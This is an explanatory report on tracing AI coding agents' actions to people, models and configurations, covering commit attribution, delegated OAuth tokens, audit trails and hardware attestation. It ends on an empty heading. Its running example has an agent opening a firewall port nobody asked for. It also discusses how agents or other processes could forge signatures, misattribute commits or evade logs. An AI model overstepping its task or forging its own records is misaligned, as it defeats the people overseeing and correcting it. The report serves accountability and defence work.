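A commit often contains both a person's work and an agent's, and an attestation about the whole commit won't separate them. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification published in January, is designed to separate them line by line. It defines a record that lists ranges of lines in each file and labels each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The record can also include the model and a link to the conversation that produced the range. To find out where line 50 came from, a developer uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, looks up that commit's record, and finds the range that includes the line.

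The format has no field for a signature. It has an optional hash for each range, so that tools can find code that has moved, but the specification's example uses murmur3, a fast function that was not designed to resist forgery. Very little is required, and a record containing only "AI, lines 1 to 50" is valid. The specification leaves it to each tool how to store the records and what to do when commits are merged. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a consultancy's assessment from April, reported early interest from teams and placed the format in the "Assess" category.

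Tools have started to fill these gaps. Git AI, an open-source extension, keeps line-level records in Git notes, which attach information to a commit without changing its hash. Somebody can therefore change a note later without affecting the commit, and Git doesn't copy notes between repositories by default. Another open-source tool, agentdiff, connects to Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and other agents. Its documentation, *agentdiff 0.1.30*, describes digitally signed records that contain the agent's name, the model, an excerpt from the prompt and the line ranges. Such a record is much better evidence than a bare Agent Trace file, as long as the agent can't use the signing key.

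### OpenFab and the identity-attributed commits draft

OpenFab is an experimental open-source project that controls the whole job instead of labelling the result. According to the TODO Group, a network for companies' open-source offices, OpenFab turns a request into a specification with automated tests, writes the code, runs the tests and signs an attestation only if they pass. A set number of people, such as two out of three, must then approve the change, and their approvals become part of the evidence. The agent's instructions are in a versioned file, so a reviewer can look up what they were at the time. The attestations stay with the repository, so people can check them offline or after the project moves to another hosting site.

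OpenFab records the code, the checks and the approvals rather than trying to make the agent's output reproducible. It covers only work done inside its own process, which is a drawback for shared software. Ana's agent was contributing to somebody else's library, and the volunteers would have had no reason to use her employer's system.

*Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) instead proposes putting the evidence in the commit message. The proposal is an individual draft at the IETF, which sets many internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and no IETF group backs this one. It expires in February 2027 unless Morrison renews it.

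The draft defines three trailers. Acted-By names a person or organisation with its own signing key, Executed-By names a bot working on their behalf, and Drafted-With names a model or tool. Further lines contain a signature and identify the key that made it. Anyone can look up the public key in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, so checking a signature doesn't depend on a hosting site's list of keys or on a login company. The draft describes gitsign's cryptography as sound, but Morrison's main objection is that gitsign depends on a login company, so users who change login provider have to start again with a new identity.

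The draft sensibly requires software to treat a model's name as information only, because a model has no key, and to reject a commit that puts a model in the Acted-By line. But the signature lines also belong to Acted-By. The draft allows a bot to hold a limited key and countersign, yet its grammar has no place for the bot's signature. In Ana's case, the signature would tie the commit to Ana or her employer, and the agent's name would remain a claim by whoever signed.

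### Testing the methods against five failures

| Method | Stolen or shared key | Another process on the machine | Squash merge | A person edits the code | The agent writes its own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's and Copilot's signed commits | Anyone able to use the key can sign as the company | Not documented | Signature lost | Not visible if made before the commit | Signature covers a false message too |
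| Sigstore with a run token | Thief needs a live token, and the log shows the use | Any process with the token can sign | Signature lost, log entry remains | Not visible if made before the commit | Platform sets the identity, agent writes the rest |
| Cursor's run tokens alone | Stolen token works for up to five minutes | Any process that reaches the socket can get one | Not attached to commits | Not covered | Cursor sets the identity |
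| Agent Trace and Git AI | Agent Trace has no signature | Any process that can write the record can forge it | Depends on the tool | Has a "mixed" label | Possible |
| OpenFab | Depends on how the operator guards the keys | Not documented | Not documented | Approvers may notice | Tests and approvals add other evidence |
| Morrison's draft | Verifiers warn about keys reported stolen | Depends on how the machine guards the key | Survives only if the files are identical | Not covered | Names of bots and models are unverified |

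A hardware module prevents thieves from copying Cursor's key, but they can still use the key if they get into the system that sends commits to the module for signing. When an ordinary developer's key is stolen, the damage is hard to undo. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024) explains that a commit stays "Verified" even after the owner removes the key. This helps people who replace old keys, but a forged commit that GitHub verified before the owner noticed the theft may also stay "Verified".

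Morrison's draft handles this better in one respect, because under it verifiers should warn about any commit signed with a key that its owner has reported stolen. But the signature doesn't cover a date, so it can't show which commits came before the theft. The draft allows an optional link to a transparency log that could show this, though it leaves the log to be specified in a future document.

Sharing a key can be just as misleading. Companies that run Cursor's agents on their own machines can have a controller use a service account's key to collect waiting tasks. Anyone who has that key can claim a colleague's task and receive a token naming the colleague. Cursor warns about this and advises keeping the key on the controller.

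**Other processes.** Cursor also says that its token identifies the run, not a particular process. The agent, the code it runs and software installation scripts can all request one. On a company's own machines, any process running under the same system user can get a token for the run. Suppose that on Monday the agent installed a package containing a malicious script. The script could obtain a token and change the firewall rule, and the change would appear in the cloud log under Ana's agent. An investigator would find the right run, because a process can't request a token for somebody else's run, but might wrongly conclude that the model had decided to open the firewall. They would need the session log, or a record of which programs ran, to correct this.

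Morrison recommends keeping a signing key in a separate helper program or a hardware device, so that other programs on a developer's machine can't copy it. But a helper that signs whatever it receives will also sign for an agent. The helper protects the developer's identity only if the developer has to confirm each signature.

Many projects squash a pull request's commits into a single new commit when they merge it. The new commit has a different hash, so neither the agent's signature nor an attestation whose subject is the old commit applies to it. If a maintainer merges through GitHub's website, GitHub usually signs the new commit itself. The commit then still has a verified badge, but the badge is evidence that GitHub performed the merge, not that the agent wrote the change.

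Morrison tries to avoid this by signing the tree hash, which depends only on the project's files, instead of the commit's hash. If nothing else in the project has changed, the squashed commit has the same files and the signature remains valid. Rebasing, in which Git reapplies commits on top of newer work, can still break the signature, though Morrison claims otherwise. The tree hash covers every file in the project, so if anyone else's change has been added in the meantime, the result will include it and the signature will fail.

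The signature can also be valid on a commit the signer had nothing to do with. If the library's maintainers fix the connection fault and somebody later restores the old files, the old signature lines would be valid on the new commit. The tree hash also leaves out the commit message, so anyone rewriting the commit can change the Executed-By and Drafted-With lines without invalidating the signature.

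The tool agentdiff identifies each record by its own ID instead of the commit's hash (*agentdiff 0.1.25*). The record survives a squash, but something still has to work out which lines of the new commit it describes. The hosting platform is best placed to keep the connection between the old commits and the new one, because it sees both. SLSA already requires the platform to issue provenance for the merged revision. The platform could list the original commits and their attestations there, though SLSA doesn't require this.

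**Human edits.** If Ana adds a commit to the agent's branch, her commit and the agent's commits stay separate until somebody squashes them. An edit made before the agent commits is harder to spot. Cursor's users can open a terminal in an agent's environment, and if Ana changed a file there, the agent's next commit could include her work under Cursor's signature. Agent Trace has a "mixed" label for this, but the label doesn't show who wrote which part.

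One remedy is to record a hash of the code when somebody makes a claim about it. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) does this for claims such as "the tests pass". The tool hashes the relevant code and its dependencies, and the claim lapses if either changes. Comparing hashes would also show that somebody had altered an agent's code after the run, but not who did it.

**Agents that write their own records** can credit the wrong person, and this has already happened by accident. *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted*, a thread on Cursor's forum, mentions a known bug in which the agent copies another person's Co-authored-by line from the project's history. The program that should add the correct name leaves the existing line in place, so the wrong user gets the credit. The thread advises users to check for this after the first run. Signing a commit with the wrong name would protect that name from later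 changes.

The best defence is to have a program outside the agent's control write the record and hold the key. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to read their tool's signing key could forge its whole ledger, and they recommend giving the key to the process that carries out the agent's actions. Kainan and Hershman likewise want session logs kept where the agent can't access them. However, Tiwari and colleagues' tool uses the same secret key to sign and check, so an outsider who could check the ledger could also forge it. That is fine inside one company, but engineers at other companies would need public-key signatures.

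Cursor's run tokens come closest to this arrangement, because the agent can request a token but can't choose whose identity it contains. In the statement for Ana's pull request, the provider's supervising program could attest to the run ID, the times and the harness version in the same way. If the agent included a summary of its own work, the supervising program's signature would show only that the agent wrote it.

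### What a valid signature still leaves unproved

Morrison's draft is unusually strict about what a signature proves. It treats a valid signature as evidence only that the holder of a key vouched for a particular set of files. The signer may not have written or read them. The signature would still be valid if a bot had acted outside its authority, or after that authority was withdrawn. The draft therefore forbids software from presenting a signed commit as supervised, reviewed or authorised.

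Attestations can only partly show that a person reviewed a change. Farrag and Saber write that in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore can show that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change. SLSA's newest level does let a platform attest that two trusted people had to agree to the change. That attestation doesn't show whether they read the code, and it relies on the platform knowing which accounts belong to people and which ones agents control.

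A signature also doesn't show that the record is complete. Suppose the provider signs the statement about Ana's pull request, every field is accurate, and the engineer verifies it. The engineer would know which run produced the commit and whom to contact at Ana's employer. They would have to take the provider's word for the model and instructions, and they would not know whether the employer had allowed the agent to contribute to outside projects. Because the statement covers only one commit, it would also leave out the firewall rule and give no sign that the same run had changed anything else.

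## How can an action be traced to the person and organisation behind the agent?

The main trace of the firewall change in Ana's story is an entry in her employer's cloud log. If the employer used AWS, the entry might look like this, shortened and with invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `eventTime` | Monday, 10:31 |
| `eventName` | AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress (adds a rule that lets traffic in) |
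| `userIdentity.type` | AssumedRole |
| `userIdentity.arn` | …assumed-role/coding-agent/session |
| `requestParameters` | Port 5432, from any address |

The entry describes the change exactly, but it does little to identify who was behind it. A team at the company created the `coding-agent` role, and every run uses it, whoever asked for the work. The last word is a session name chosen by the program that takes on the role, and this program enters the same word every time. If ten of Ana's colleagues were also using the agent that morning, any of their requests could have led to the change.

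If Ana had run the agent on her laptop with her own cloud login, the entry would name her, and an investigator would reasonably think she had opened the port herself. That is arguably worse than an entry naming a shared role, because an investigator can easily see that a shared role doesn't identify who acted, but could accept a wrong name without looking further.

In both cases the agent is using someone else's authority, and the credential doesn't show this. Standards for delegated access are meant to fix the problem by naming both the agent and the party whose authority it uses.

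### Tokens that name two parties

Most of these standards build on OAuth, which lets people connect one online service to another without handing over a password. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the charter of the group that maintains OAuth, describes it as a way to grant an application limited access "without sharing their long-term credentials, or even their identity." For Ana's agent it would work like this:

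1. The agent sends Ana to her employer's authorization server, the system that issues access tokens.
2. Ana logs in there and sees what the agent wants permission to do.
3. If she agrees, the server gives the agent a token with a limited scope and an expiry time.
4. The agent includes the token in each request, and the service checks it before acting.

The agent never sees Ana's password, and the company can cut off its access without locking her out. The token usually identifies Ana and the client, which is the software registered to request tokens. A client ID normally covers every copy of a product, so it would identify the provider's agent but not Monday's run. In November 2026, the OAuth group discussed this gap with WIMSE, an IETF group that works on identities for running programs. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity standards and followed the meetings, says people have often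 been imprecise about whether they are identifying a piece of software or one instance of it.

OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 extension, allows a token to identify the agent as well as Ana. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token representing Ana and an actor token representing itself. The server returns a new token that identifies Ana in its subject field, `sub`, and the agent in its actor field, `act`. A service that receives this token can tell that the agent is making the request on Ana's behalf.

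The extension also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Ana. A product that supports token exchange may therefore leave no trace of the agent, so a company choosing a product should ask which kind of token it issues.

### Workload identifiers

The agent needs its own identity before it can present an actor token. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, gives each program an ID that looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://provider.example/coding-agent/run-1002`. Here `provider.example` is the trust domain, the organisation or system that vouches for the program, and whoever runs it decides what goes after it in the ID. When a program requests its identity, software on the machine works out which program it is, for example from its system user or container, and issues it a short-lived certificate or token.

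WIMSE is developing standards for workload identities that have to work across several systems. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) treats an AI agent as a special kind of workload and uses WIMSE's credentials for it. The program generates a private key and keeps it, and the credential works only with that key. Somebody who copied the credential from a log file couldn't use it, whereas they could use a copied bearer token.

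SPIFFE doesn't require a run ID, however. If the provider named every run `spiffe://provider.example/coding-agent`, the credential wouldn't distinguish Ana's run from anyone else's.

### Ana's delegation chain

Agents often start other agents. Suppose that on Monday Ana's agent had passed the network problem to a subagent, which then changed the firewall. A token for the subagent could look like this:

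```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://cloud.example/network",
  "scope": "firewall.write",
  "exp": "Monday, 11:00",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://provider.example/run-1002/network",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://provider.example/run-1002"
    }
  }
}
```

(A real token gives the time as a number.) The outer `act` field identifies the subagent making the current request, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that started the subagent. Under the token exchange standard, a service should consider only the subject and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the request. The earlier actors are listed for information, which is mainly useful to an investigator.

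The token is accurate, yet it could easily mislead. With Ana as its subject and `firewall.write` as its scope, it looks as if she gave the agent permission to change the firewall. She only asked for a library update. The permission came from the team that set up the role, so the full delegation chain has two starting points:

| Who passed on authority | Who received it | What it covered | Where the evidence is |
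|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's platform team | Any run using the `coding-agent` role | Changing network rules | Permission settings in the cloud account |
| Ana | Monday's run | Updating the library for the new database | Her ticket |
| Monday's run | The network subagent | Changing firewall rules until 11:00 | The subagent's token |

The subagent then used that authority to open the port, and the cloud log recorded the result. An investigator with only the token would miss the first row and might misread the second.

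Proper delegation could also have prevented the change. The employer could have limited an agent acting for Ana to actions that both Ana and the agent were allowed to take. If Ana had no right to change the firewall, the authorization server would not have issued the token. The shared role instead let anyone who could type a request use the platform team's permissions.

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, a subagent gets narrower authority than its parent, and nobody along the chain may remove or reorder earlier entries. It is less clear whether the service receiving the request needs to know about the subagent. Flanagan argues that it is reasonable to want such details in some circumstances, but not everyone involved in a transaction needs them.

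### Crossing into another organisation

Ana's agent runs on the provider's servers but makes changes in her employer's cloud account. The employer's systems cannot rely on an identity issued by another company unless someone has arranged for them to trust it. A draft OAuth standard for chaining identities across domains handles this with two authorization servers, one for each organisation. The agent requests a token from the provider's server that is addressed to the employer's server. It presents that token to the employer's server and receives a new one, which the employer's services accept.

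The provider and the employer have a contract, so they can set this up. The library's volunteers have no such arrangement with the employer. The code-hosting site accepts the pull request because it recognises the provider's account, and the volunteers can trace the request only as far as that account.

A delegation chain can also break inside a single organisation, because many systems still accept stored API keys or browser cookies, which have no actor field. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the IETF auditing proposal described below, asked for guidance on how a chain should work when one step uses such a credential. If the agent had used an API key to change the firewall, an investigator would have to match the provider's session log to the cloud log by time and account. That may work when few runs use the key, but it is guesswork when dozens do. The *Minutes for IETF 125 AI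 Agent Security Side Meeting* list "loss of security context" among the gaps in current standards.

### What the big cloud platforms record

AWS, Microsoft and Google can all record more than the name of a shared role, but each leaves out something Ana's investigator would want.

AWS's guide to access management describes a field called source identity, which a program can set when it takes on a role. AWS then records the value in the session's log entries, and the program can't change it, even by taking on another role. A company that accepts tokens from a provider can have the provider put the value in the signed token, so the agent can't choose it. If the provider put `run-1002` there, the firewall entry could be traced directly to Monday's run. The company has to set this up itself, and a role that doesn't require a source identity will work without one.

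AWS also sells AgentCore, a service for hosting agents, which can issue a token identifying both an agent and the user it is working for. The agent uses that token to get credentials for other services. But its calls to AWS itself normally go through a role, so running Ana's agent on AgentCore wouldn't automatically record her name with the firewall change.

**Microsoft** gives agents their own kind of identity in Entra, its directory of users and programs. According to Microsoft's documentation for Entra Agent ID, administrators create these identities from a shared template called a blueprint. An identity can have a sponsor, a person accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether it should continue. This gives an investigator a person to contact, which a role name or run ID does not. The sign-in logs mark sign-ins by agents, and an agent working for a signed-in user gets a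 token that identifies both the agent and the user.

Entra can also give an agent a user account for systems that accept only users. The agent's actions through that account could easily look like a person's in any log or report designed on the assumption that every user is human.

Google Cloud comes closest to logging a chain of delegation. The `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` field in its audit logs lists, in order, the identities that acted through a service account, so an investigator can follow the list back to the first one. However, the field covers only delegation that Google's systems handled. If the provider's software started the sequence, that software would be the first entry, and Ana would not appear. Google also issues SPIFFE-style identities to agents on its hosting platform, but these identify a deployed agent, which may carry out many runs for many people.

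These records last longer than the seven days that GitHub keeps Git events. AWS keeps a searchable history of changes like Ana's for 90 days by default, and Google keeps the equivalent for 400 days. But each log covers only its own platform, so none of them would connect the firewall rule to the pull request that the same run opened.

### Research proposals for agent identifiers

Researchers proposed ways to make that connection before these products existed. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier and letting people who deal with that instance look up information about it. Identifying each instance suits an investigator well because an instance is close to what this report calls an agent run, but it doesn't settle who should be able to look up which information.

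South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, focused on the link to a person. They proposed three tokens built on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and the third, a delegation token, refers to both and sets out what the agent may do. The paper also proposed translating a user's ordinary-language instructions into access rules that a machine could enforce and a person could inspect. In Ana's case, this might have turned "update the library" into permission to edit one repository, which would have kept the agent away from the firewall.

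Much of the standards work since then has also extended existing login systems. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposed a demonstration project using standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, and asked for comments on how to tie an agent's identity to a person's and how to log its actions so that any change to the record can be detected. The paper sets no requirements. The IETF approved a new charter for its OAuth group on 4 June. In the IETF's record of the vote, a reviewer welcomed the draft's mention of "extensions for authorization of automated agents working on behalf of users."

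There are now so many proposals that even specialists have trouble telling them apart. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) describes two independently developed schemes, both called AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version would extend OAuth, while Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which publishes OpenID Connect. WIMSE has its own project, the AI Identity Management System. Outside the IETF, W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* minutes (2026) record a demonstration of an identity and delegation framework for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools.

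The OAuth group is also examining whether some of OAuth's long-standing assumptions hold when agents act with less direct human involvement, according to Flanagan (2026) in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. The group held a series of online meetings in September 2026 and scheduled more for October. The proposals it discussed are at different stages, and discussion by the group doesn't make any of them a standard.

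### The AUDIT architecture

AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) deals with reconstructing what an agent did, while most of these proposals deal with what an agent is allowed to do. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three went wrong and therefore doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

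In their design each party records its own part, and a shared trace ID connects the records. There are four types:

| Record | What it captures | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies and approvals | Ana's request for the library update |
| Delegation | One party giving authority to another | The agent lets the subagent change firewall rules |
| Authorization transition | Permissions being granted, widened, narrowed or withdrawn | The subagent's permission starts, then expires at 11:00 |
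| Action | A command taking effect | The port opens to the internet |

Each record also points to the event that led to it. An investigator could follow these pointers from the open port back to Ana's request and find that nobody had asked for a firewall change. If the code-hosting site recorded the trace ID, the investigator could also use it to find the pull request.

The sample records in the draft, which share a trace ID, show how this might work in practice, probably unintentionally. In one, an agent adds a calendar event at 10:00, apparently with permission to write to the calendar. In another, a user approves that permission at 10:02, and until then the agent could only read. The conflict is presumably an oversight, since Kühlewind and Birkholz present the samples as separate illustrations with placeholder fields. But an auditor who found such a pair in real records would have good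 reason to ask how the agent wrote to the calendar before the user approved it.

The draft's text makes the user the subject of every token issued for a run, but its sample token makes the agent the subject and names the user only in a new field. A service that hadn't adopted that field would be unable to identify the user from such a token.

The draft proposes that services record requests as they arrive, to avoid relying on an agent's own account. It is inconsistent about this, since one passage has the agent generate the action records and another has them produced where the action took effect. For Ana's firewall, the cloud company should write the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want an independent auditing service to sign important records and enter them in a transparency log before the records leave the environment where they were created. Instead of using an outside store, agents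 could keep records themselves and send copies to the agents they deal with, but this requires more trust in the operators.

According to the draft, the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. Adoption is a more ordinary problem, because a trace ID helps only if each company along the way passes it on and keeps a record. Companies have less reason to do this when their records would embarrass them.

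### The IETF's decisions on AUDIT

In May 2026 Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to prepare a working group, which can turn a draft into a standard. The request, Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argued that existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of what happened but have no shared way to connect a user's intent with the resulting actions. It proposed a new data model for the records. The rest of the work would adapt existing standards, for instance by adding a field to web requests.

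The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July without giving a reason in the request's public history. The proposal overlapped with several existing groups, including OAuth and WIMSE, which may have counted against it, but that is a guess. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised architecture in September, and AUDIT got a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco after all.

The session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to start a working group. The agenda ruled out presentations of specific solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter. One of the three use cases was setting up cloud systems in companies, which is close to what Ana's agent did. Such a meeting can't create a working group, because the IETF's leadership has to approve a charter. The architecture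 was an individual draft with no formal standing when it went into the meeting, and companies can't yet buy or require "AUDIT-compliant" logs, because the term has no settled meaning.

### The privacy objection

A trace ID that lets an investigator connect Ana's pull request to her firewall rule also lets other people link her actions, which is the risk behind Flanagan's warning about tracking people across contexts. An agent might help somebody find affordable housing, manage a medical condition or look for a new contract without the current client knowing. Its requests can also reveal more than ordinary browsing does. Visits to several airline websites show that someone may be travelling, while instructions to find a suitable cheap flight can also reveal the person's medical condition and a job interview they are keeping from their employer.

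Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that even with the prompts removed, their records would reveal that a task exists, roughly how large it is and who took part earlier in the chain. Similar tracing data from ordinary software already helps people profile accounts and scout systems for attack. They suggest several remedies, which fit the three main replies to this objection.

Each service can receive a different **pseudonymous identifier** for the same person or task. The library's volunteers might see `requester-7K2` and the cloud company `requester-Q91`, and neither could tell that both identifiers referred to Ana. This would stop them from building a shared profile of her, but also from discovering that the same run had harmed them both, which is one of the things an investigator most needs to know. Only someone with the list matching the identifiers could make the connection.

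The operator can keep that list private and open it only when something goes wrong. In one version, the chain that leaves Ana's employer contains an opaque code in place of her name and the agent's, and the employer's audit store holds the only record linking the code to those names. The engineer whose service crashed could quote the code and ask the employer to investigate. This protects Ana well, but it leaves the engineer dependent on the company whose agent caused the fault. The company might refuse, or might already have deleted the list.

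Kühlewind and Birkholz's other version encrypts the identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them. An outside auditor could then connect the records without the company's help. Somebody would still have to decide who can be an auditor and what justifies reading the identifiers. The draft leaves these rules to later documents, though they are at least as hard to get right as the cryptography. If any service could unmask a user after any fault, the encryption would protect very little, but requiring a court order would be far too slow for an engineer trying to stop a faulty agent.

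**Proof of authority without a name.** A service often needs to know only that an agent has permission, and Flanagan points out that this doesn't necessarily require knowing who gave it. The cloud company could accept a token showing that the employer allows this run to change firewall rules until 11:00, with no mention of Ana. OAuth's charter similarly promises access without sharing the user's identity. This is the best of the three replies for deciding whether to allow the request, because nobody collects a name. It doesn't help trace the action afterwards unless the token also includes a reference that the employer can match to a request.

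For Ana, the replies combine fairly well. Outsiders could see her employer's name, a contact address and a code for the run, while the employer kept the record connecting that code to her. Her employer already knows what she does at work, so she loses little privacy. The arrangement works much less well for a volunteer who runs an agent at home to fix open-source bugs. The volunteer is both requester and operator, so naming the operator identifies the volunteer, and there is no company to keep such a record. The volunteer could use a pseudonym that a hosting site or provider can trace, but that company would then hold the link between the volunteer and everything their agent did under that name.

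## Can anyone prove which model, instructions and tools were running?

A delegation chain can link an action to Ana's employer and Monday's run without showing which model, instructions and tools were running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid SPIFFE credential while it runs a compromised model. An agent with badly written instructions or a tampered tool can also present a valid credential. An operator can record most of its own configuration exactly, and hardware can provide evidence for part of that record. The model is harder to verify because many agents call one that runs on another company's servers.

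### What stays fixed during a run

| Part | When it can change |
|---|---|
| Harness version | Normally between runs, though some harnesses update themselves mid-session |
| Standing instructions | When the harness loads them, usually at the start |
| Tools | Descriptions usually load at the start, but the server behind a tool can change at any time |
| Permissions | When a grant expires or somebody widens it |
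| Skills (packaged instructions and scripts for one kind of task) | Whenever a person or the agent installs one |
| Memory | Whenever the agent saves a note |
| Retrieved text | Whenever the agent searches or opens a page |
| Model | Whenever the provider changes what a model name refers to |

A list made when the run starts can be accurate for the first two rows but out of date within minutes for the rest, so the harness has to record changes as they happen.

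Retrieved text is especially hard to reconstruct afterwards. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) repeated 50 queries against a collection of 1,060 documents, using a common kind of search that matches text by meaning. For 80% of the queries, the search didn't always return the same documents, so an agent's query and search settings aren't enough to establish what it read. The paper's system keeps every version of a document in a chain of hashes and logs which version an agent received. This works for documents that an organisation manages itself, but the harness would have to save a copy of a web page or a stranger's bug report.

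The operator can't observe a change of model unless the provider reports it. In a sample record by Kainan and Hershman, the harness requested `claude-opus-4-8`, and the model that answered was `claude-opus-4-8-20260701`. If the provider later pointed the shorter name at another version, the operator's settings would look the same.

### A manifest for Ana's agent

A configuration manifest lists the parts of a configuration with a hash for each. To make one, the harness hashes each part as it loads it, writes the hashes in a fixed order and then hashes the whole list. Suppose that on the Friday before Ana's request, someone at her company edited one line of the agent's standing instructions. "Ask before changing network rules" became "Change network rules if the tests need it". With invented values, the manifests before and after would look like this:

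| Part | Thursday's run | Monday's run |
|---|---|---|
| Harness program | 5c20… | 5c20… |
| Provider's built-in instructions | 91da… | 91da… |
| Employer's standing instructions | 3f8e… | **c614…** |
| Tool descriptions | a2b7… | a2b7… |
| Permissions | 77f0… | 77f0… |
| Model name | e07b… | e07b… |
| Whole manifest | d95c… | **08ea…** |

An investigator can compare the last row to see whether anything changed, then find which part did. The hashes don't show whether the edit was a new rule or a corrected comma, so the employer needs to have kept both versions of the text.

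The model's row is the weakest, because the operator of an agent that uses a hosted model can hash only its name.

Kainan and Hershman point out that a session that never loaded a rule file can still produce a commit. A manifest made by hashing the files in the employer's repository could therefore list a safety rule that the model never received. It is better to compute the hashes in the program that sends text to the model, provided the agent can't tamper with that program.

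Software bills of materials list the components of a product. Kainan and Hershman explain that the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, help people find every product containing a vulnerable package, but not the agent session that introduced a change. A bill of materials for AI can add the model's name, but the name gives no information about the run. TRACE, a draft specification they describe, records the model's identity, the policy in force and a hash of the tool transcript, but doesn't connect these to a commit. Kainan and Hershman's own format makes that connection through an in-toto statement, the signed format described earlier. However, their format makes tool versions optional, so two runs could list the same tools while using different code.

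An operator can use a manifest before a run as well as after a fault. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a monitor compares the model, the code of selected tools and the hash of the system prompt with approved values, and refuses to start the agent if any of them differ. This would have stopped Monday's run unless someone had approved Friday's edit. The published version is a simulation. Its checks are unsigned and run only once, when a request first arrives, so they would miss a tool that changed partway through the run.

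### Remote attestation, step by step

A manifest is the operator's own account of its own software. Anyone who could swap the harness could also make the replacement report the old harness's hash. Remote attestation addresses this by moving part of the recording into hardware that the operator can't easily rewrite. If the provider ran Ana's agent on a suitable machine, the process would go like this:

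1. **The machine measures its software.** As it starts, it hashes each component before running it, from the firmware up to the harness. It adds each hash to a register in a security chip, and the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded.
2. **The hardware signs the measurement.** A verifier sends a nonce, a random value for one-time use. The chip signs the nonce and the register values with a key it holds.
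3. **The verifier compares the values.** It checks the signature, the nonce and the manufacturer's statement about the chip. It then compares the measurements with the ones that approved software should produce.
4. **The relying party decides.** Ana's employer, for example, could let the agent into its cloud account only if the verifier reports a match.

The nonce stops a dishonest operator from reusing an old good report. Because the verifier is separate from the relying party, the employer doesn't need to know how to read register values, but it does have to trust the verifier.

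Attribution also requires linking the report to a particular action. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) makes this link by having the chip sign a hash of the agent's recorded outcome together with the nonce. In a small test, the verifier accepted a good report, flagged one with a different model measurement, and rejected both a replayed old report and a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature. The test used a software emulation of the chip and a stand-in value for the model, so it shows that the message exchange works, but not that real hardware would resist an attacker.

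Measurements made at startup can also become out of date. An agent that has since installed a skill or read a malicious web page would still produce a perfect report. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which is about agents on supercomputers, therefore proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. In Ana's case, checking actions against a limit such as "edit one repository" would have caught the firewall change, whatever software was running.

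### What confidential computing can cover

Confidential computing adds protection while the software runs. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor whose contents are protected even from the machine's operating system, and newer GPUs offer a similar mode. Together they can protect the harness, the model and the data passing between them.

Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), covers nearly a whole configuration this way. It measures the agent's code, the models, the small add-ons that adapt them and the user's input, then issues a report that includes the results. To save time, it skips components it has already measured. The model has to be on the protected machine to be measured, so an operator could do this with an openly published model but not with one it can reach only through an API.

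This protection takes much less computing time than the cryptographic proofs described below. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls it an efficient alternative to those proofs, which the paper describes as prohibitive. It also adds maintenance work, because each harness release needs a new approved measurement.

Protected hardware also shifts trust to the chip maker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that customers must rely on the manufacturer's keys, firmware and resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. The approach also depends on particular GPUs and doesn't extend to the specialised AI chips called TPUs and Trainium. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Nvidia's white paper on its H100 GPU excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the protection covers. This exclusion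 matters when the company under suspicion has physical access to the machine.

Recent failures had more ordinary causes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at Phala, which sells model access on protected hardware, where the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, another such company, an attacker got in between 6 and 8 November through flaws in the company's proxy and in the software serving the model inside the protected machine. Attestation there could have been accurate, because the approved software was itself vulnerable.

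Publishing the code does give outsiders a chance to find such holes. Volunteers had reported in August that NEAR AI's control routes needed no password, although they missed the two steps the attacker used. Miller also describes public logs that keep old attestation certificates, so people can still check what ran on a given day. An investigator who starts a week late, as in Ana's case, would need such a log.

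### The operator sees only a model name

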